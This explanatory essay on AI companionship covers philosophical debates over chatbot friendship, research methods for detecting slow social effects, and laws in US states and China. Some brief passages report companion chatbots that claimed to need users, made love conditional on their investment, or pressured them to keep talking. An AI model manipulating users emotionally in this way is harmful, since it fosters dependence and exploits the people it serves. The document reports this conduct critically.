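The best-known critic of AI companionship is Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has studied people's bonds with machines since the days of robotic toys such as Furbies. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?* (Laine Perfas, 2026), she objected even to chatbots calling themselves "I", because the word suggests somebody is there. However good the conversation, the chatbot doesn't care what its user does next.

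Turkle also thinks that intimacy requires risk. A friend who hears a shameful secret might be shocked or bored, and might tell others. A chatbot removes most of that risk, but Turkle believes people learn empathy by being vulnerable with each other, according to WFDD's *If bot relationship feels real, should we care it's not*.

The first objection, that nobody is there, is about what chatbots are and doesn't depend on whether using them affects anyone. The second is a prediction that people will lose empathy or start to judge their friends by what a chatbot can deliver, as Turkle told Hayes (2026) in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*. The three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots gives modest support to the part about how people judge their friends.

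### What a friend does that a chatbot can't

Philosophers who doubt that a chatbot can be a friend often start from Aristotle. He distinguished friendships based on usefulness or pleasure from the best kind, in which each friend wants the other to do well for the other's own sake. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, hold that friends care about each other in this way, know about and welcome that care, and share some of their lives.

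The usual objection to AI friendship is that software can't care about its user. Lott and Hasselberger accept this, but argue that the user can't be a friend to the software either. A friend cares about the other's good for its own sake. A dog has a good of its own, since it can be healthy or miserable whatever anyone wants from it, while an app can work well or badly only in relation to what people want it to do. A user can enjoy the app, depend on it and be upset when it changes, but it has no good of its own for the user to care about.

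Lott and Hasselberger can accept that love need not be returned, because their argument requires only that it benefit someone. This answers a common defence of one-sided love. The roboticist Kate Darling compares robots to pets, which people love without expecting equal care in return, and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker proposes a category of "e-friendship", in which affection runs only from the person to the robot. Lott and Hasselberger's argument covers only existing kinds of AI. If a future system had experiences that could go well or badly for it, a user could care about its good.

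Symons and Sanwoolu think special obligation is what AI companionship lacks. If a girl forgets her lunch, her father is allowed to bring it to her without dividing it among all the children who have none. She can expect him to favour her, and that expectation is part of what makes him her father and not just a kind adult. Many other benefits of relationships, such as feeling understood, could in principle come from a machine or even a pill.

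Symons and Sanwoolu argue that human attention is precious partly because it is limited. In the film *Her*, a man discovers that the AI he loves is talking to thousands of other people at the same time. A human girlfriend would have had to give up other things to be with him. A company could imitate this limit by capping how many relationships its AI has, or by making it tire. Symons and Sanwoolu reply that the AI still could not weigh loyalty against fairness, because it can optimise only one measure of value.

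That reply isn't convincing. A process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that cares about several, as evolution did when it selected for reproduction and produced people who care about loyalty and fairness. Their point about sacrifice is stronger. Artificially limiting an AI's attention would make that attention scarce, but it wouldn't mean the AI was giving up anything it wanted.

### Recognition

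In *Digital loneliness*, Jacobs (2024) explains the loss in terms of social recognition, an idea associated with the philosopher Axel Honneth. Recognising someone means treating them with empathy and respect, as a person who counts. Jacobs argues that loneliness is a sign that other people have failed to recognise someone, by overlooking them or valuing them only for their usefulness.

Suppose a man falls ill and his old colleagues stop inviting him out. A chatbot might detect that he is sad and cheer him up. He might stop feeling lonely, but he still wouldn't be invited out or belong anywhere. Jacobs calls what the man gets from the chatbot an illusion of recognition, and compares AI companionship to an echo chamber in which people are really talking to themselves.

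Jacobs still sees a temporary role for AI companions. They could give very isolated people practice at conversation, and should then help them reach other people. Jacobs's example of technology that does this well is *Pokémon Go*, a phone game that sends players outdoors and has led some severely withdrawn people to play with others. This recommendation suits people who can recover a social life, but it offers less to a 95-year-old woman who has outlived her friends and may have no other company to move on to.

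### Does this make AI company bad?

Some philosophers think AI can meet even Aristotle's standard for the best kind of friendship. Danaher (2019) argues this about robots in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*. We can't see into our human friends' minds either, so we judge whether they care by how they consistently behave. *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes the conclusion that it would be arbitrary to hold robots that behave the same way to a stricter test.

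The same behaviour can be better evidence of caring when it comes from a friend than when it comes from a chatbot. A friend who drives across town at midnight has given up sleep and has a mind broadly like ours, so we can reasonably infer that they care. Developers train chatbots on human writing and on people's ratings of their replies. That training could teach chatbots to produce caring sentences whether or not they care, so the sentences are much weaker evidence.

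A friend's decision to stay means something because they could leave. In *Captive friends*, Weijers (2025) asks whether AI companions can be friends when most of them cannot end the relationship. Some people like this about them. A participant in *The Real Her?* (2025), a study of young adults' views on AI love, said there was no need to worry about how the relationship would end because "I have full control over it".

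Some traditions don't require equal give and take in relationships. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) points out that for Epicurus, a friend is someone who reduces our fears and helps us live in peace, and reciprocity may not be strictly necessary. Confucian ethics values unequal relationships such as those between parent and child. But this offers limited support for AI companionship, because a child still has duties to a parent, and the parent can still be proud or hurt.

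Talking to a chatbot isn't necessarily bad, even if the critics are right that no chatbot can be a friend. A novel can't be a friend either, and nobody thinks less of a widow for reading one in the evening. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius makes this distinction in University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*. Chatbots can't be ideal friends because they can't care about us, though many human friendships fall short of the ideal too. Chatbots can still be fun, give useful advice and help some people become better at talking to their human friends.

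Tiberius still thinks that AI replacing human relationships would be a dystopia, however much people enjoyed it. According to Open Forum's *Artificially yours…*, a review of a book by Tiberius, the central distinction is between being loved and feeling loved. A woman's friends might secretly find her tedious and visit only for her cooking. Even if she never found out, most of us would think her life was worse than she believed. If we are right, a relationship is worth more than the feelings it produces.

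Unlike the woman in this example, who is wrong about her friends, many users know what a chatbot is. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), about half of the Replika users studied believed that Replika had genuine humanlike qualities. The others were ambivalent, and everyone in the study recognised that chatbots left gaps only people could fill. A user who knows that nobody is there still lacks something, but the chatbot hasn't deceived them about it.

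Critics therefore need a further claim about the effects of AI companionship to show that it is bad. In *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne argue that users risk becoming dependent, losing social skills and losing the motivation to see people, while a company profits. These claims could justify calling AI companionship harmful if evidence supports them, but so far the evidence for lost social skills in particular is mostly indirect.

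### When there is nobody else

A second group of writers would judge AI companionship by how users' lives go. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who co-wrote the paper "In Praise of Empathic A.I.", makes this case in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025). Roughly half of Americans over sixty say they are lonely, depending on how pollsters ask. Some have outlived their friends, and others can no longer see well or leave the house. Rich people can pay for company, but there isn't enough money or staff to give everyone else a sympathetic listener every day.

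Bloom thinks loneliness is usually useful. Like hunger, it prompts people to act, for example by calling a friend or being better company. But some old or cognitively impaired people can't act on it, so it only makes them suffer. It would be cruel to refuse them a chatbot because it isn't a real friend. The same reasoning might apply to a bereaved man in the worst months, or someone too anxious to talk to strangers, though both may be able to act on their loneliness later.

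AI companions might also help the people around their users. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion could take on some of the emotional work that exhausts human carers, who could then save their energy for when it matters most. A daughter who no longer has to answer her father's same worried question 20 times a day may be better company for him in the evening, but she may also visit less often because she assumes he is all right.

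None of the loneliness trials recruited people for being isolated, so there is little evidence about the people Bloom has most in mind. Bloom cites a study in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot for several weeks and improved more than people who received no treatment. That comparison is relevant to someone who can't get a therapist, but it can't show whether a chatbot works as well as a therapist.

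Turkle replies that governments have chosen to make human care scarce by cutting funding for therapy and social work, and that technology companies then offer chatbots to fill the gap. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) likewise acknowledge that AI companions may relieve loneliness but argue that companies exploit people's need for companionship. If Turkle is right about public spending, councils have a reason not to count a lonely widower's chatbot as a substitute for a visitor, but that doesn't give him a reason to delete it. Other technology, such as the video calls and online groups mentioned in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, could also connect him with people.

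### What if other people lose company?

If we judge AI companionship by how people's lives go, we have to count everyone, including people who don't use it. Suppose ten neighbours meet for coffee every Thursday, and they all enjoy it more when more of them come. The morning is worth 10 points to each person when ten attend, 9 when nine do, and so on. Then they all get AI companions. A morning with the AI is worth 11 points to four of them and 7 to the other six.

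The four stay at home. Coffee is now worth only 6 points to each of the others, so they stay at home too. The total falls from 100 points to 86:

*4 × 11 + 6 × 7 = 86*

Everyone chose what was best for them at each step, but six of the ten ended up worse off. An observer who saw all ten at home with their chatbots might conclude that they preferred AI to each other, even though six of them would rather have had the old coffee morning.

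Suppose there are also three housebound neighbours who could never come, and the AI improves their Thursdays from 2 points to 7. They gain 15 points in total, slightly more than the 14 the others lost. Whether AI companionship does more good than harm can therefore depend on how many people are truly isolated and how much company the others lose. The best outcome here would be for the housebound neighbours to have the AI and the other ten to keep meeting.

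This objection undermines the argument that AI company is good for anyone who enjoys it, but not Bloom's argument, which is about people who can't go out for coffee. Nobody has measured whether the friends of AI users end up with less company. The people who gave up AI for two weeks saw somewhat more of others, which suggests that friends could be losing some company.

### Adults may choose their company

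The liberal position is that adults don't need to justify their choice of company. Neil McArthur, who studies sexuality and technology, argues in Coast Reporter's *More people are considering AI lovers, and we shouldn't judge* that we should respect people's intimate choices when they harm nobody else. He points out that human relationships are risky too, and that distress in them is strongly associated with mental illness. Most people also have several relationships that do different things for them, so a chatbot need not be anyone's only close relationship.

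Liberals can also point to a long record of false alarms. People have called many changes in intimacy a decline, including unmarried couples living together and, more recently, online dating. In 1958, Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and by 2021, 94% did. This record is a good reason to distrust disgust at unfamiliar relationships. It doesn't show that AI romance is harmless, because we tend to remember the warnings that proved wrong, and those earlier relationships were between two people who could both be happy in them.

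The example of the neighbours' coffee morning is also consistent with the liberal position. The four who stayed at home did the others no wrong, since nobody is obliged to spend Thursdays with their neighbours. But the example shows that people can dislike the result even when everyone's choice is respected.

A choice also deserves less deference if someone pressured the person making it. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to need them and made love conditional on how much they invested in the relationship. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him. *AI Companions and Family Law* notes that the law already intervenes in human relationships when an imbalance of power makes them harmful, and argues that a similar imbalance exists between users and technology companies. McArthur has called for governments to hold companies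 responsible when their chatbots encourage harmful behaviour, so he wouldn't necessarily object.

### Adaptive preferences

A harder problem for the liberal position is that circumstances can shape what people want. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by coming to want only what they can have. Someone with such a preference may be satisfied, but that isn't good evidence that they have what is best for them.

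Imagine a man who starts to lose his hearing at 60. Dinner with friends becomes exhausting, so he stops going and types to a chatbot instead. Two years later he says that he prefers the chatbot and never much liked dinners. Then he gets a good hearing aid. If he soon starts having dinner with his friends again, his preference was probably an adaptation to losing something he valued. If he goes to several dinners, hears everything and still prefers the chatbot, we have much better reason to believe him.

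The man's preference adapted to his hearing loss, but using a companion can also shape preferences directly. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults, some participants described their AI relationships as largely one-sided and focused on their own needs. The researchers suggest that getting used to this could make the demands of human partners feel like a burden. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues more generally that people's preferences change through their relationship with an AI, so a developer can't treat those preferences as a fixed target. In the British trial, a month with a warmer chatbot increased people's wish for AI companionship, which is some evidence that this happens.

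Outside influence shapes nearly all preferences, so it isn't enough to discredit a preference for AI company. A cello student learns to love practising, and marriage changes how people want to spend a Saturday night. It seems to matter more whether people would still approve of the change if they understood how it came about, and whether they could reverse it. The cello student wanted to change, but someone who learned that a company had designed their AI companion to make leaving feel cruel might not approve.

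The idea of adaptive preferences is also easy to misuse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people who dismiss disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as adaptive are often just assuming that disability is bad. Similarly, a critic who dismisses every contented AI user's satisfaction as adaptive has assumed that human company is better for them, which is what the critic was supposed to show. The possibility of adaptation makes users' satisfaction weaker evidence that AI company is good for them, but it doesn't entitle anyone to overrule them.

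### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Symons and Sanwoolu agree with Bloom on more than their titles suggest. They accept that isolated people will probably be better off with AI companions if human company really isn't available. Bloom, who defends AI company for the old and impaired, worries that other people, especially the young, will no longer be pushed to make themselves understood. In practice, they disagree mostly about people who could have human company but find it tiring.

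Some of that disagreement is about facts. McArthur predicts that AI lovers won't replace human ones, while Turkle believes people are already turning away from each other. If heavy users still had as many close friends after ten years, Turkle's view would look much weaker. If those friends turned out to be lonelier, Bloom would have to count that as a cost, and McArthur would find it harder to argue that choosing AI company affects nobody else.

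No trial could settle whether having someone who cares about you is valuable apart from how it feels. Symons and Sanwoolu imagine a future in which all the data favour AI and philosophers still disagree. If evidence emerged that an AI system had a good of its own, Lott and Hasselberger's objection would no longer apply to it, but its users would have to ask whether it was fair to keep a companion that couldn't leave.

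The positions also differ on what to do while the facts are uncertain. A liberal wants evidence of harm before anyone interferes with an adult's choice of company. A critic may answer that slow harm will be hardest to prove once people are used to it, because they may no longer miss what they lost.

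## How could a slow change be detected?

The surest way to detect a slow change would be to ask large numbers of people the same questions about their relationships and their AI use for many years, starting before most of them have an AI companion. Researchers can also learn from sudden events, such as the closure of a service, that take companions away from people who didn't choose to give them up. One such event happened in China in the summer of 2026, but so far researchers have studied only how users reacted, not how their lives changed afterwards.

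### Why it is hard

Lonely people are more likely to choose AI company, and people who use it in the same way can have very different lives. Freeland Fisher's *What we miss when we're missing relationship data* describes a 2026 survey of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 by the Rithm Project, a group that studies young people and AI. Eighteen percent relied on AI for emotional support. One group of these users mostly had someone to turn to in person as well. In a second group, only 7% always had someone, and this second group was more than twice as likely to feel an urge to use AI more and more. A study that recorded only AI use would treat the two groups as one.

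People who don't use AI are also becoming rare, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and those who remain will be a bad comparison group. Someone who has never used a chatbot by 2030 may be very old, very poor or opposed to AI on principle, and any of these could affect their social life.

The products also keep changing. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company altered or ended people's relationships with an AI companion, across 19 services. Some companies replaced the underlying model, one cut the visible chat history to 14 days, and others shut down. The list isn't exhaustive and mostly leaves out changes that upset no one, so the true number is higher. If someone becomes lonelier over a year in which their companion changed twice, it is hard to tell whether long use or the changes were responsible.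 The problem would be worse in a ten-year study, because the original product might no longer exist by the end.

### How many people a study needs

Small effects require large studies. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

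*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²*

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

| Effect (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 |
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |

Few trials of AI companionship have had 390 people in each group, and none described so far has come close to 6,300. These are also the numbers needed if nobody drops out. If a fifth of participants leave, a trial has to recruit about 7,900 people per group to finish with 6,300.

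Researchers need fewer people if they measure them at the start as well as the end. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first one roughly halves the number needed. Zhao and colleagues benefited from this adjustment in their two-week experiment, which they had designed to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD. They found a drop in loneliness of 0.10 SD (p = 0.028). Those figures imply that an effect had to reach about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, an experiment like this would detect it only about one time in five, and the estimate would then be too large. Their result is good reason to run a larger trial, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

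National averages are even less sensitive. Kirk and colleagues estimate that 4% of British adults use AI for company or support every day. If this made them 0.2 SD less satisfied with their friends and affected nobody else, the national average would fall by 0.008 SD, and detecting that would take two national surveys of about 245,000 people each. A single survey of about 5,100 people would be enough to detect the 0.2 SD difference between daily users and everyone else, but that comparison is again open to the selection effect.

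### What the dispute over social media taught

Researchers spent much of the 2010s arguing about whether social media harmed teenagers' mental health, largely using data from the same few surveys. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran thousands of defensible analyses of data from more than 350,000 adolescents. The results varied with the analyst's choices, and digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Jean Twenge and colleagues replied that heavy users were often about twice as likely as light users to have low well-being.

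Both descriptions can be true of the same data, because a correlation can be tiny across a whole population while the heaviest users do much worse than others. But neither side could tell from these surveys whether social media had made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spent more time on it. More data of the same kind would have made the estimate of the correlation more precise without answering that question.

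Facebook's early history provided a better test. From 2004, the company opened its site to American colleges one group at a time. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it. They found that its arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Unhappy students choosing to join Facebook could hardly explain this result, since the date of access depended on their college.

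Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report two trials in which researchers paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 American election. Some people stopped for six weeks and others for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. By the formula above, detecting effects of that size takes roughly 4,400 people per group for Facebook and 9,300 for Instagram. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025) puts the number of paid participants at about 35,000, so the researchers had enough.

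Zhao and colleagues applied this design to AI, giving the comparison group a one-day break. When everyone takes a break, participants have a harder time guessing what the researchers hope to find, and the two groups should drop out at more similar rates. But the method leaves out the people who matter most for studying companionship. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who regards a chatbot as a husband would probably refuse.

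A paid break also can't measure a change in norms. A woman who leaves Facebook for six weeks may miss invitations from friends who still use it, whereas students at a college without Facebook organise their parties some other way. The college study therefore included effects on students who never joined, which a trial of individual breaks would miss. But it measured the effects of Facebook as it was from 2004 to 2006, and the site had changed greatly by the time the results appeared.

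AI companies could create similar opportunities by releasing new features first in randomly chosen regions. Researchers could also use age limits. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in late 2025, which allows a comparison between people who were just under 18 and people who had just turned 18. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, although some 17-year-olds will have lied about their age, and many people leave home at 18.

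### What to measure every year

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that testing a model before release can't predict all its effects, so governments should keep collecting information once people are using it. It compares this to medicine, where the American drug regulator monitors effects across the population and can add warnings to a drug or withdraw it. It proposes that governments link information about how people use AI with information about what happens to them.

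The first recommendation is to collect incident reports. These would help with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but surveys and usage data matter more for detecting slow change.

The cheapest step would be to add a few questions to national surveys that already cover loneliness and friendship. The new questions would need to cover how often people use AI for company and for what purpose. Their wording would need to stay the same every year, or a change in answers caused by new wording could be mistaken for a trend.

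Time-use diaries would help to test displacement. In the American Time Use Survey, people describe what they did the previous day and who was with them, which is more reliable than asking how much they socialise in general. The diary would need a separate code for talking to AI, or an evening with a companion would look like computer use. It would also have to allow for people who chat to a companion while doing something else.

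Birth cohort studies, which follow people born around the same time for decades, could help detect change among children who have never known life without chatbots. Britain's Millennium Cohort Study follows about 19,000 people born around 2000, who reached adulthood before ChatGPT existed. If researchers asked today's children the same questions about friendship at 14, they could compare the two generations. The younger group also lived through a pandemic in early childhood, so chatbots wouldn't be the only difference. But within that group, researchers could check what each child's friendships were like before they first used an AI companion.

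Companies have information that surveys can't provide. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment ended, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported using it less than the comparison group (by 0.43 SD), but the usage records that 326 participants shared showed no clear difference. The records covered only ChatGPT and fewer people, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates.

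Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask companies how many users they have, where those users live and what they use AI for, such as therapy. British law already lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary sharing is easier to arrange, but the companies with the most to hide may be the least willing to take part. To protect privacy, users could choose to donate their own records, or companies could analyse conversations with software and release only totals, much as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude. Regional totals would be easy to share but would not be very informative about companionship. Linking survey answers to respondents' own usage records, with their consent, would be more useful.

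A slow change would be hard to detect without good information about people's relationships. Freeland Fisher, who has spent a decade trying to get schools to collect it, argues that most of them know very little about whom their pupils can turn to. This information matters even for people who don't use AI as a companion. In the Rithm survey, some 40% of the young people used AI only for information and tasks. About half of that group felt much less connected to others than the other half did, and were more than twice as likely to feel that their problems were a burden to people. If they start asking AI for help because they don't want to bother anyone, a count of companion users will miss them.

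People can see their friends as often as before but confide in them less, so counting friends isn't enough. A survey could ask people who they first told about their last serious problem, whether they felt understood, and when a friend last came to them for help. It could also ask their partners the same questions about them, since a partner may have noticed a change that the person hasn't.

Whoever runs a monitoring system should decide in advance which changes would count as a warning. If the system tests 50 indicators every year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it will produce two or three alarms a year on average even if nothing is changing.

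### Closures as natural experiments

When a company shuts down a companion, all its users lose it at the same time, whatever else is happening in their lives. Do and colleagues studied seven million Reddit posts and comments written from 90 days before to 14 days after 19 such closures and changes. They also followed forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to allow for events that affected everyone's mood.

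Their method, an interrupted time series, extends the earlier trend past the event and measures how far the posts depart from it. Leaving out the comparison forums, the model is:

*y(t) = α + βt + D(t) × (θ + ψt)*

The first two terms are the trend from before the event. *D(t)* is 0 before the event and 1 from the day it happens, θ is the immediate jump, and ψ is the change in slope afterwards. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. For stress, θ was 0.056 and ψ was −0.0038 a day, so at that rate the increase would disappear after about 15 days. Loneliness showed no clear average change, although it rose more when companies offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations.

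The distress people feel after losing an AI companion is different from the effect of having had one. People who quit smoking often feel worse for the first few weeks, even though smoking was bad for them. To find out whether people see more of their friends without a companion, researchers would have to follow them for months. They would also need to track the same individuals rather than a forum as a whole, since an upsetting event may change who posts there.

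### The Chinese closures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, as China's rules on humanlike AI were about to take effect, three of the country's largest technology companies removed customised characters from their general-purpose chatbots (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Companions Disappear*).

| Chatbot | Characters removed | Access to old conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | No longer shown after removal |
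| Qianwen (Alibaba) | 10 or 15 July | Ended with the removal |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | Until 15 October |

Qianwen (also known as Qwen) has two dates because Alibaba's notice gave 10 July for humanlike and user-made characters and 15 July for its other customised agents. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app, Maoxiang. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that many users also moved from Doubao and Qianwen to several other services.

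It isn't clear how many people lost a companion. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), Doubao had 26 million monthly users and over eight million customised characters in May 2024. By June 2026 it had 382 million users, but nobody has published a newer count of characters. Many of the characters weren't companions. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) explains that people could also turn the chatbots into tutors or assistants. Fortune's headline about "millions" of bereft users is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the published figures.

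Yuanbao's users lost their characters two weeks before Doubao's did, so researchers could compare the two groups during that gap. Doubao's users would be a good comparison group for only about three days, because ByteDance announced Doubao's closure on 3 July and they may have started grieving then. Comparing Doubao with Qianwen could show whether keeping access to old conversations helps. Data from users of Xingye and Maoxiang, which stayed open, could show what would have happened without a closure, although these apps also changed their rules and many people moved to them from the others.

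The best comparison may be between Doubao users who lost an AI companion and those who lost an AI tutor on the same day. Only ByteDance, which runs Doubao, has the records to tell the two groups apart, so researchers would need its cooperation.

The closures can serve as a natural experiment whatever the companies' motives were, as long as changes in users' social lives didn't cause them. An analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought that weak commercial prospects were a factor as well as the rules.

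A bigger problem is that many people didn't stop using companions. Sixth Tone describes a woman who had exchanged over 35,000 messages with a Doubao character modelled on her former boyfriend. After the closure, she moved her data to Maoxiang and also paid to create another version elsewhere. Researchers would have to count her among those who lost a companion, because excluding everyone who found a replacement would leave only the least attached people. If half of the users replace their companions, the average effect of a closure will be about half the effect of going without one, and a study will need four times as many people to detect it.

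In the first study of the closures, Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 posts on the social network RedNote, with about 3,400 comments and replies, from 10 April to 10 August. Some users kept their old accounts in the hope that the companion would return, while others copied its personality and memories to another service and found that it felt like someone else. The researchers chose posts for variety and did not try to estimate how common these reactions were or what the closures caused. Of the 34 posts they selected from after the closures, 14 were no longer available when they collected the discussions. Do and colleagues' study doesn't cover the closures, because the events in it end in May 2026.

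Neither study can show whether people saw more of their friends once their companions had gone. A 24-year-old student in Kunming told Sixth Tone that she had come to spend more than five hours a day with her Doubao character. She might now spend those hours with classmates, with another chatbot or watching videos, and testing the displacement hypothesis requires knowing which. With so many users, researchers could easily find enough people to study, but it would be hard to establish what those people's social lives were like in June, because anyone asked now has to rely on memory.

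Researchers may be better prepared for another possible closure because they already have a measurement from before it. Character.AI, which still had about 12 million monthly users, filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and may shut down if it finds no suitable buyer, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Zhang and colleagues had already asked 439 of its American users, in their follow-up survey, how much time they spent with other people. If the service closes, a third survey could ask them again and compare the answers. By the formula above, a group of 439 could reveal only a fairly large change.

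## What do laws on companion chatbots require, and which slow effects do they reach?

Laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, respond to signs of suicidal thinking, and protect children. The newest American laws also restrict flattery and simulated emotion. These restrictions may matter more for slow change, but they apply mainly to minors. China forbids companies to foster emotional dependence in users of any age. Nobody has yet shown that any of these rules affects people's relationships with one another.

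### Twelve states, four duties

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four duties that recur in the laws.

All twelve laws require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. Ten add duties towards minors, such as blocking sexual content, avoiding rewards for continued use and giving parents some control. Several also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. New York was one of the two states without these duties towards minors, but it passed a second law in October.

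Washington forbids chatbots from telling any user that they are human, while several other states forbid this only with minors. Most states require companies to take reasonable measures against harmful conversations with children. Connecticut bars a company from offering a child a companion chatbot at all if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of such conversations.

Lawmakers have focused on children and suicide mainly because of federal pressure and a series of deaths, especially that of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose family says ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, explains that a White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety, so several states concentrated on minors. The report's count of 16 states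 with chatbot laws includes laws on other kinds of chatbots.

### California's two laws

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any chatbot that gives humanlike replies and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The company needn't have intended the chatbot as a companion. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

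SB 243 requires a company to tell adults that its chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. The company must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured when a company breaks the law can sue it for at least $1,000 per violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. Companies that admit children must then switch off push notifications for them and limit their use to one hour per session and two hours per day. They must also switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 or older. Only a parent can change these settings.

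The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing certain things with a child, including expressing romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and using flattery "disproportionate to the context".

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks it poses to children and take steps to reduce them. But under the law, psychological harm counts only if it is "severe". If a chatbot made a million teenagers slightly less patient with their friends, none would have suffered severe harm, and the company could truthfully report that it had found no psychological harm that counts under the law.

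Companies must also hire an independent auditor by January 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, and every two years after that. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and how it tested its safeguards (CalMatters, 2026). The company sends a summary to the state's attorney general and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can ask for the full report if there is cause. These audits could show that a company switched off notifications as promised, but they don't require anyone to find out whether children then saw more of their friends.

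SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's requirement that minors get reminders every three hours. The deletion seems to take effect in January 2027, six months before the new protections begin, so for those six months California may require less for children than it does now.

### New York's list of banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. Some concern acute dangers, such as encouraging self-harm, but at least half concern the way people become attached. According to the text in New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot may not do any of the following with a minor:

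- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- ask about the user's emotions without being prompted
- use personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before

If a 15-year-old mentions an exam on Monday, the chatbot can't ask on Tuesday how it went.

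The law covers almost any generative AI that people can talk to, including general-purpose chatbots. It exempts customer service and research tools only if they can't discuss anything else. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

The most useful part of this design for addressing slow change is that the attorney general only has to prove that the chatbot flattered a child, not that the flattery caused harm. By contrast, a family that sues under California's SB 1119 must show that the child suffered actual harm, which would be very hard if the harm was a gradual loss of interest in friends.

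### China's rules on dependence

China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and style of communication and provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) adds that the measures probably don't apply to companies based abroad.

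Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and they need a parent's consent to offer children under 14 any other service of this kind. For users of all ages, companies may not make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a goal of the service. They must also let people leave a conversation easily, without trying to keep them talking. This last rule addresses the emotional pressure that an audit described by De Freitas found in five companion apps.

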